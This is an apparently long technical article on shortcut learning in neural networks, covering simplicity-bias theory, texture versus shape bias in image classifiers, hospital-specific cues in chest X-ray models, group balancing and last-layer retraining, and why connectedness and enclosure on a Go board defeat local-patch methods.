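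*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theoretical result that this bias is unavoidable in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, but absent in linear models. The two-input model is linear but only partly fits this result. Its bias towards the larger cue fades with enough training if there are exceptions, but remains if there are none.

In recent work on images, high availability has outweighed predictivity. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines networks trained on collections of textures. The networks learned from a few low-frequency components (gradual changes across the image), even though the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the label better. This happened with different random seeds. When the experimenters removed low-frequency components from the training images, the networks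 could learn from the fine detail.

Fourier analysis writes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases determine how the waves line up to form edges. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that simple image classifiers use the amplitudes before the phases. This early preference for amplitudes need not last as training continues.

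### A proof for a rule that no single input reveals

In logistic regression, both weights start growing at once. The cue has a bigger advantage when the intended rule combines several inputs, none of which predicts the label on its own. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example has *d* inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two inputs, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third input is a cue that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are random.

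Their network has one layer of ReLU units, whose outputs it multiplies by a second set of weights and averages. They train both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Training proceeds as follows:

1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as its output weight.
2. The two weights then reinforce each other, because the gradient on each is proportional to the other, and the cue's weight grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.
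3. The cue soon gives the ordinary examples large margins, so their gradients shrink. The cue's growth slows down, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

The proof covers a training run where the number of examples is roughly *d* times a power of log *d*, which is enough for this kind of network to learn XOR without the cue. With the cue, accuracy on ordinary examples approaches 100% as *d* grows, while accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero.

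The result requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also requires small starting weights and large batches of new examples. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and a simplified analysis of a single unit. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, when exceptions were common enough, some units switched to XOR after about 500 steps while others kept using the cue.

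In the single-unit analysis, the XOR weights grow at a rate proportional to

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the cue at 1%. In this simplified analysis, as in logistic regression, the cue delays learning of the intended rule but does not prevent it, as long as exceptions keep appearing in the training data.

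In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, whereas SGD with small batches favours the intended feature. This seems to conflict with the proof. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

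Their theory assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature, so it leaves out the stage when the cue gains its lead in the XOR model. They also use squared error instead of logistic loss, and their argument relies on the randomness of small batches, which the very large batches in the XOR proof mostly average out. The two results can therefore both be correct, but neither predicts which feature will dominate in a convolutional network trained on board positions.

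### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave the path of training aside and ask which solution gives the shortest description of the data. To send someone the labels of *N* examples, we could first describe a predictive rule and then supply the information needed to correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

cost of describing the rule + *N* × average cost of each label given the rule

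A simple shortcut has a short description but needs more corrections. The intended rule takes longer to describe, so its total length, including corrections, is shorter only when the number of training examples, *N*, is large enough.

Suppose the intended rule always gives the right label but takes 4,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per label, so the intended rule gives a shorter total description of the labels after about 50,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99.9% of the time, this takes about 350,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right, its total description stays shorter no matter how much data is added from the same source.

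More data can also introduce a shortcut. In one test by Marty and colleagues, networks had to classify coloured handwritten digits as small or large, and colour was a simple but unreliable cue. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using colour to using shape. In a separate test, the images had a strip of pixels containing one of many watermarks, which predicted the label better than the digit's shape but took many examples to learn. Here, networks switched from shape to the watermarks as the training set grew, so a smaller training set gave a more robust network.

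The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task, but the predictions relied on measurements of the networks themselves. The researchers estimated how hard each rule was to learn by measuring how quickly a network learned it when the other features were uninformative. The theory thus predicts the outcome of a competition between features from how the network learns each one alone, and it doesn't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

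The theory also assumes that training finds the shortest description and that each candidate rule uses separate features. In the experiments, networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other and used both near the switching point. The texture results fit the theory poorly, since those networks relied on the less predictive components. Either the datasets were too small to justify the longer description that the more predictive components require, or gradient descent failed to find the shortest description.

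### When a strong shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found cases where balancing the data to make the cue useless hindered learning of the intended rule, although balancing should help if shortcuts crowd out that rule. Each example was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied how often the cue agreed with the label, from 50%, where it is uninformative, to 90%.

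The experiments used small transformers, which make their comparisons through components called attention heads, with 30 random seeds for each configuration. A run counted as successful if it classified all 2,048 test sequences correctly in at least one check during training. The cue gave the wrong answer in every test sequence.

| Network | Cue agrees 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
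| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the ordinary examples produce almost no gradient. The exceptions then dominate the updates, and a network with enough capacity can use them to learn the sum. Pezeshki and colleagues described the same loss of gradient, but here it helps the network learn the intended rule. At 90% agreement, exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as ordinary examples in the network with two layers and two heads. The ratio was still about 9 in the smallest network, which never learned the sum, so a strong gradient from the exceptions is not sufficient.

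The XOR simulations show the opposite trend from the two-layer transformers. The XOR network learned the intended rule only when exceptions were common enough, and in a run with 10% exceptions the cue kept it from learning the rule. The transformers did best with 10% exceptions. They rarely or never learned their rule when the cue was uninformative, whereas the XOR network learns its rule more easily without a cue.

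The tasks may account for some of the difference. The parity of the sum depends partly on the parity of the largest number, so a network that has learned the cue has already done part of the calculation. The same is true of the other three tasks in the study, because each cue is the remainder of one of the numbers in the sum. A cue unrelated to the rule, such as the colour of a digit, might not help.

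The finding is also fragile. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 largest networks still succeeded at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut. With an easier range of numbers, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data. In a version based on remainders after division by three, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

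### What remains of the intended feature

A network that gives the wrong answer when the cue is reversed may still contain the intended feature, as the logistic regression did, or it may have failed to learn the feature even though its architecture could represent it. Yunis examined these possibilities using the joined digits and vehicles.

He trained a four-layer, fully connected network in repeated rounds. After each round, he used singular value decomposition to find the input directions that each layer's weight matrix responded to most strongly. He then started again with new weights and blocked the top three directions from every earlier round.

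In the first round, which was ordinary training, swapping the digits between classes produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced more than 70% error. The network could therefore learn to use the vehicles, but did so only when Yunis blocked the directions it had used for the digits. Its error on ordinary held-out images also rose because the vehicles are harder to classify. The method failed on larger image networks.

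Yunis also trained probes to identify the vehicle from the networks' middle layers. Accuracy was 65% for networks from early rounds and 69% for those from late rounds, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%, so the early networks appear to have kept some information about the vehicles without using it for their answers. But Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as powerful as the network.

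Deep Feature Reweighting, a repair that retrains only the last layer, relies on the earlier layers having kept the intended feature. The separate groups of units in the XOR simulations support this assumption, but *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) provides evidence that it may not hold in deep image networks.

Researchers gave photographs a cue that nearly always matched the class, such as a faint digit in the corner. They then compared networks that had some layers in common but whose other layers were trained on different data. For example, they could train the early layers on images with the cue and the later layers on clean images. If the network then performed worse on clean test images than one trained entirely on clean images, the early layers had lost information that the later ones needed.

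Tsoy and Konstantinov tested four architectures, three of them convolutional, and found that no single block of layers accounted for the whole problem in any of them. Shallow layers contributed mainly by encoding the cue, and deeper layers mainly by losing features that would have been useful on clean images. Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that earlier layers have discarded. Because the pattern varied between datasets and architectures, they recommend deciding for each case which layers to repair.

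## Local patterns in image recognition

A convolutional network can detect a small pattern, such as a patch of fur, in its first few layers, but it has to combine information from across the picture to recognise an animal's outline. If the small patterns are enough to identify the animal, gradient descent can lower the loss without the network learning to use the outline. Photographs are convenient for studying this because experimenters can cut, blur and repaint them, and people can take the same tests as the networks.

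### Adding up evidence from patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that can use only small patterns. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cover a single point and so don't widen the receptive field. In the resulting BagNets, a unit in the top convolutional layer depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

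A BagNet computes 2,048 features **f** for each patch and multiplies them by a set of weights **w** for each class, which gives the patch's evidence for that class. It then averages the evidence over all *n* patches:

evidence for a class = (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **f**(patch)

The network's answer is the class with the highest average. Averaging discards position, as global pooling does, so the network does not use information about how the parts of an object fit together. Five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

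Averaging over patches works because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose a patch's evidence for one class over another averages +0.2 when the first class is correct and −0.2 when the second is, with a standard deviation of 1. A single patch points to the right class 58% of the time. The average of 100 independent patches has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is right about 98% of the time. A 224-pixel image fits 169 non-overlapping patches of 17×17 pixels. Neighbouring patches often look alike, though, so they add less than independent ones would.

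ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the five classes the network rates most likely. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, accuracy rose to 87.6%.

The networks average the evidence from all patches, so Brendel and Bethge could trace each answer to particular patches. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. They recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts. They also used the flamingo's beak, which is at least part of the bird, but the fingers are a shortcut because they would be missing from a photograph of a tench in a pond.

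BagNets can classify most ImageNet images using only small patterns, but an ordinary network might still use the whole shape. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, an older convolutional network, behaves much like a BagNet. When they scrambled the overall layout of photographs but kept the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

They also masked patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect of masking well-separated patches equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks, which apparently use wider context.

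### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ordinary networks on pictures where local patterns and overall shape point to different answers. They made 1,280 such pictures using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The four networks in the study had classified all the source images correctly.

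People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This percentage, called the shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The experimenters then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They trained networks on either the original or the restyled photographs and tested them on new images of the same kind:

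| Network | Receptive field | Original photographs, top-5 | Restyled photographs, top-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | unrestricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restyling the images removed most of what the smallest patches had contributed, but the unrestricted network could still use larger structures, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Changing the images led to a different rule, as changing the architecture had in the star-and-moon experiment.

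The network trained on restyled images ranked the correct label first for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both restyled and original images, then fine-tuning on the originals, raised this to 76.7% and improved object detection. Geirhos and colleagues attributed these gains to a shape-based representation. However, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson measured the fine-tuned network's shape bias at 20.5%, slightly below the 21.4% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The network may have learned better shape features, but when shape and texture conflicted, its answers still mostly followed texture.

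### The effect of cropping

Convolutional networks might rely mainly on texture because of how convolution works or because of the images they are trained on. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the training images matter more.

They first trained networks to classify images with conflicting shapes and textures, either by shape or by texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

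The researchers then examined data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. A standard method cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The crop often loses the object's outline but keeps its surface. When the researchers cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Random cropping reduced shape bias, but distorting colours, blurring and adding noise increased it by making surface detail less reliable. Combined with larger crops and longer training, these distortions raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Replacing every convolution with attention, which weights nearby points according to their content, barely changed the shape bias.

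Shape bias does not show how often a network names neither the shape nor the texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the conflicting pictures, the texture in 48.4%, and something else in about 40%. The most shape-biased network named neither in 38%.

### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflicting pictures are an unfair test. The "textures" include colours and pieces of outline as well as surface detail. Style transfer also spreads them over the background, so they fill more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

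In their own experiment, they weakened one feature at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed the images to reduce texture and converted them to grey to remove colour. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs.

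| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

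The experiment with conflicting pictures tests which cue the network follows when two disagree, while the experiment that weakens a feature tests how well the network does without it. A network can follow texture whenever the cues conflict and still recognise the object when texture is missing. Similarly, the two-input logistic regression failed on reversed cues but not on blanked ones.

The experiments also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crowded with bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count only repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. They suggest that a preference for local shape may explain the earlier result.

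However, the figures of 80% and 28% don't establish that local shape matters more than texture, because the experimenters weakened the two by different amounts. In their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape.

Shuffling also damages small patterns. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33-pixel patches lie wholly within one piece. Even BagNet-33, which ignores arrangement, would therefore lose much of its evidence. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the features can't be fully separated and that the cuts may create misleading edges.

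The results are compatible if ResNet-50 with basic training depends on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, which could be called either texture or local shape. It seems able to do without much of the overall outline, since it scored 83% on the 3×3 grid. The claim that convolution itself imposes a preference for texture has much weaker support, because changing the training images or training method altered the results so much. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it relied more on texture in aerial and satellite images and more on colour in medical ones.

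### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In medical images, a shortcut can involve the equipment instead of the patient. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

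The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A convolutional network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH, so this rule correctly orders about 73% of random pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image. Most of the remaining pairs come from a single site and count as half because they tie. When the researchers tested the network on each site separately, where knowing the hospital didn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai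 and 0.733 at the NIH.

The network could easily have identified the hospital. A second network, trained to identify an image's source, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from both sites. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the source. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

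To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the network to use this cue, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they divided the cases differently between the sites:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
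| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the disease was correlated with the hospital, the better the network scored on the same two sites and the worse it scored in Indiana. Choosing a network by its held-out score would favour the shortcut, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Combining data from the two sites may still have helped, since the network trained on all the original data from both scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725) alone.

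In a more extreme case, many developers of COVID-19 detectors trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

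Saliency maps highlighted the side markers, arrows and edges of the images as well as the lungs. To test whether the markers affected the prediction, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds less.

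Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so a network could also use them on outside images. Performance dropped sharply when they drew the positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 datasets for specific cues. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues, such as side markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduced software that checks X-ray collections before training and selects images for people to review.

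### Balancing the groups

If the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis only because pneumonia is more common at one site, equalizing the rate of pneumonia across sites removes the correlation. More generally, developers can group the training images by label and cue, then give every group the same influence by discarding images from the larger groups or weighting each image's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group.

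In the two-input model, balancing makes the cue wrong in half of the examples. Its contribution then settles at ½ log(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Of the four combinations of bird and background, the largest has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56, so reweighting to balance them would count each image in the smallest group about 62 times as heavily as one in the largest. In a second test, CelebA, the network has to classify whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the images, so gender serves as a cue.

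Researchers compare methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues report these figures for ResNet-50:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| On a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained on balanced images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A balanced subset of Waterbirds can have at most 224 images, since the smallest of its four groups has 56. Training on so few images still gave a much better result for the worst group than training on all 4,795. This worked partly because the network had already learned general features from ImageNet.

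*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that discarding or reweighting data worked about as well as more complicated methods. It also found that knowing each image's group matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

### Retraining the last layer

Discarding most of the images wastes what the network could learn from them. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this with Deep Feature Reweighting:

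1. Train a network on all the images in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer, which converts features into scores for the classes, and freeze all the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small, balanced set of images, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant features.

Only the third step requires knowing each image's group, and it amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. The balanced images came from the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the label, so a network that stops using the background misclassifies some images it used to get right.

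Since the other layers are frozen, the features that the new last layer uses to identify the bird must already have been there. In ordinary training, the original last layer had simply learned to give too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested this without any retraining. They trained a network on images where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on birds with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had barely reduced the first network's ability to recognise birds.

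Some of that ability probably came from ImageNet, which includes many birds. The researchers therefore ran another test on networks that started from random weights. Each image joined an easy digit in the top half to a harder picture in the bottom half, like the images in the work on simplicity bias.

When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify images by the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked for handwritten digits and clothing in the bottom half, but not for cars and trucks. A few exceptions to the cue, or a smaller difference in difficulty, seem to be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if its answers depend mostly on the cue.

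Retraining only the last layer was less effective against texture bias. Training a new last layer on restyled photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them reached 81.4%. Hermann and colleagues had found that probes could use ResNet-50's last convolutional layers to identify the shape in pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, with 66.2% accuracy compared with 6.25% for guessing. Some shape information was therefore available, but apparently not in a form that let a new last layer match full training.

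Tsoy and Konstantinov found, in experiments that included Waterbirds and CelebA, that deeper layers lose some of the intended features. Retraining the last layer can still work if enough of these features remain, but it is less reliable when more are lost. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains vulnerable to misleading cues.

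Both remedies require someone to identify the cue first. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They noticed only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

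## Connection and enclosure: properties no small patch reveals

A BagNet can classify most photographs by adding up evidence from small patches. The same method fails to determine whether two Go stones belong to the same group or whether a point lies inside a wall of stones, both of which matter constantly in the game. Either answer may depend on an unbroken line of stones that runs across the whole board, and a single gap anywhere in it can change the answer.

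### One loop or two

Here are two arrangements of 36 black stones, each on an otherwise empty board:

```
one group                two groups

X X X X . . X X X X      X X X X . . . . . . . . .
X . . X . . X . . X      X . . X . . . . . . . . .
X . . X . . X . . X      X . . X . . . . . . . . .
X . . X X X X . . X      X . . X . . X X X X X X X
X . . . . . . . . X      X . . X . . X . . . . . X
X . . . . . . . . X      X . . X . . X . . . . . X
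X X X X X X X X X X      X X X X . . X X X X X X X
```

The stones on the left form one closed loop and those on the right form two, yet every 3×3 pattern occurs equally often in both. Both arrangements have two corners of each of the four kinds, the same total length of horizontal sides, and the same total length of vertical sides. Separate sides are also too far apart to appear in the same 3×3 window. A network that averaged evidence from 3×3 patches, as a BagNet does with larger ones, would therefore produce the same output for both arrangements. The same is true of larger patches if the loops are enlarged.

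A small patch also cannot show whether a point is enclosed. In the fifth row of the left arrangement, the point just to the right of the first stone is inside the loop, and the point just to the right of the last stone is outside it. The 3×3 patches around these two points are identical, with three stones down the left side and nothing else.

### Minsky and Papert's theorem

A network with separate weights for each part of the board could tell these two arrangements apart, because their stones are in different places. But separate weights don't solve the general problem. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that no "diameter-limited" perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that computes a set of features, multiplies each by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. In a diameter-limited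 one, each feature can be any function of the points in one small region. *Hiding Figures* explains that the book's cover, which shows a single curve beside a double one, illustrates this theorem.

Four figures are enough to prove that no small patch reveals whether a figure is connected. Each figure has four long parallel lines, joined in pairs at each end in one of two ways. Way A joins the first line to the second and the third to the fourth, while way B joins the second to the third and the first to the fourth.

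| Left end | Right end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | two loops, side by side |
| A | B | one loop |
| B | A | one loop |
| B | B | two loops, one inside the other |

If the lines are long enough, no feature depends on both ends. Let *L* be the total evidence from features near the left end, *R* the total from those near the right end, and *M* the total from the rest. To accept both single loops, the perceptron needs

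*M* + *L*(A) + *R*(B) > θ and *M* + *L*(B) + *R*(A) > θ

where θ is the threshold. To reject both double loops, it needs

*M* + *L*(A) + *R*(A) ≤ θ and *M* + *L*(B) + *R*(B) ≤ θ

Adding the first two conditions gives 2*M* + *L*(A) + *L*(B) + *R*(A) + *R*(B) > 2θ. Adding the other two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

Some properties of a whole figure can be established by checking every small neighbourhood. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert give the example of line drawings, which, unlike other pictures, have no interior points.

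Connectedness itself becomes a local property if the figures have no holes. Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, notes that this result surprised Minsky and Papert at first. For stones on a board, a simple count explains it:

groups − holes = stones − adjacent pairs + filled 2×2 blocks

A hole here is an area that stones surround with no way out, even diagonally. Every term on the right-hand side can be counted from patches no larger than 2×2. If there are no holes, the right-hand side equals the number of groups. Both arrangements above have 36 stones, 36 adjacent pairs and no filled blocks, so the right-hand side is zero for each. The left arrangement has one group and one hole, while the right arrangement has two groups and two holes.

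A network trained only on positions without loops could get every one of them right by using this count, without tracing which stones connect to which. The count would be a shortcut, and it would give the wrong answer for a position with a closed loop. Strong Go programs do misjudge circular groups, though not necessarily because they count this way.

### A chain of 199 stones

The theorem doesn't apply to a deep convolutional network whose receptive field covers the board, because later layers combine what earlier ones have computed. Eighteen layers of 3×3 filters are enough to link opposite corners of a Go board. But that figure assumes that the signal can travel in a straight line, and a group of stones can wind back and forth:

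```
X X X X X X X
. . . . . . X
X X X X X X X
X . . . . . .
X X X X X X X
. . . . . . X
X X X X X X X
```

This chain has 31 stones on a 7×7 board. On a 19×19 board, the same pattern has 199 stones: ten full rows of 19 and nine single stones joining them. Its ends are in two corners on the same side of the board, 18 points apart in a straight line but 198 steps apart along the chain.

The simplest way to check whether the chain's ends connect is to mark the stone at one end and have each layer pass the mark to neighbouring stones. After 18 layers, the receptive field extends from one end of the chain to the other, but the mark has only reached the end of the first row. The mark needs 198 layers to reach the other end, or 180 if the filters pass it diagonally across the turns. In the 39-layer network described on the Chessprogramming wiki, it would get about a fifth of the way. Removing one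 stone from the middle of the chain would split it into two groups but change only nine of the board's 3×3 windows.

Other methods need fewer layers. A network could work out which edge points of each small block are connected within that block, then merge neighbouring blocks into larger ones. If each merge doubled the width of the blocks, five merges would cover the board. But the network would have to learn this method during training and track many connections at once. A chain of 199 stones is also very unlikely to occur in a real game, so training on games does little to teach a network to trace one.

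### Inside or outside a curve

*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih et al., 2021) studied enclosure by training networks to label every pixel of an image as inside or outside a closed curve. The images contained only the curve, so the networks couldn't rely on texture or familiar objects. They also couldn't memorise every curve, because there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible curves in a 32×32 image.

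They first proved that networks of practical size can solve the problem exactly, using two known methods. One is to draw a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means the pixel is inside. They showed how to do this with dilated convolutions, whose filters cover a wider area because they have gaps between their weights.

The other method, colouring, starts by marking the border of the image as outside and then repeats two steps:

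1. Spread the mark to all neighbouring pixels.
2. Erase it from any pixel on the curve.

When the mark stops spreading, the unmarked pixels are the curve and its inside. Each round uses only information from a 3×3 neighbourhood. A convolutional LSTM is a recurrent network that applies the same filters at every step and stores a grid of values between steps. It can carry out the whole procedure with a single 3×3 filter.

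To find out what networks learn, the researchers generated three families of curves on 42×42 images, called Polar, Spiral and Digs. Each had 95,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing between trained networks and 10,000 for testing. They counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every pixel off the curve correctly. They trained several thousand networks per dataset and reported the best.

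A dilated network, a two-layer convolutional LSTM and U-Net (a popular network for medical images) all scored close to 100% on new Polar curves after training on Polar curves of the same complexity. They did not generalise to other families. Training on both Polar and Spiral curves did not make them generalise to Digs either. U-Net did better on Digs after training on Polar curves alone than after training on both families, and the dilated network's score on Polar and Spiral curves fell by more than six percentage points when it trained on both.

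Villalobos and colleagues also looked at the images that most strongly activated some units in the dilated network. Some units in the second layer responded to close parallel lines, and some in the sixth responded to the space at the centre of a spiral. The training curves have these features, but they are not necessarily related to whether a point is inside the curve. The LSTM had learned to spread the outside mark from the border, but not to stop at the curve. It also spread the mark from the curve in both directions.

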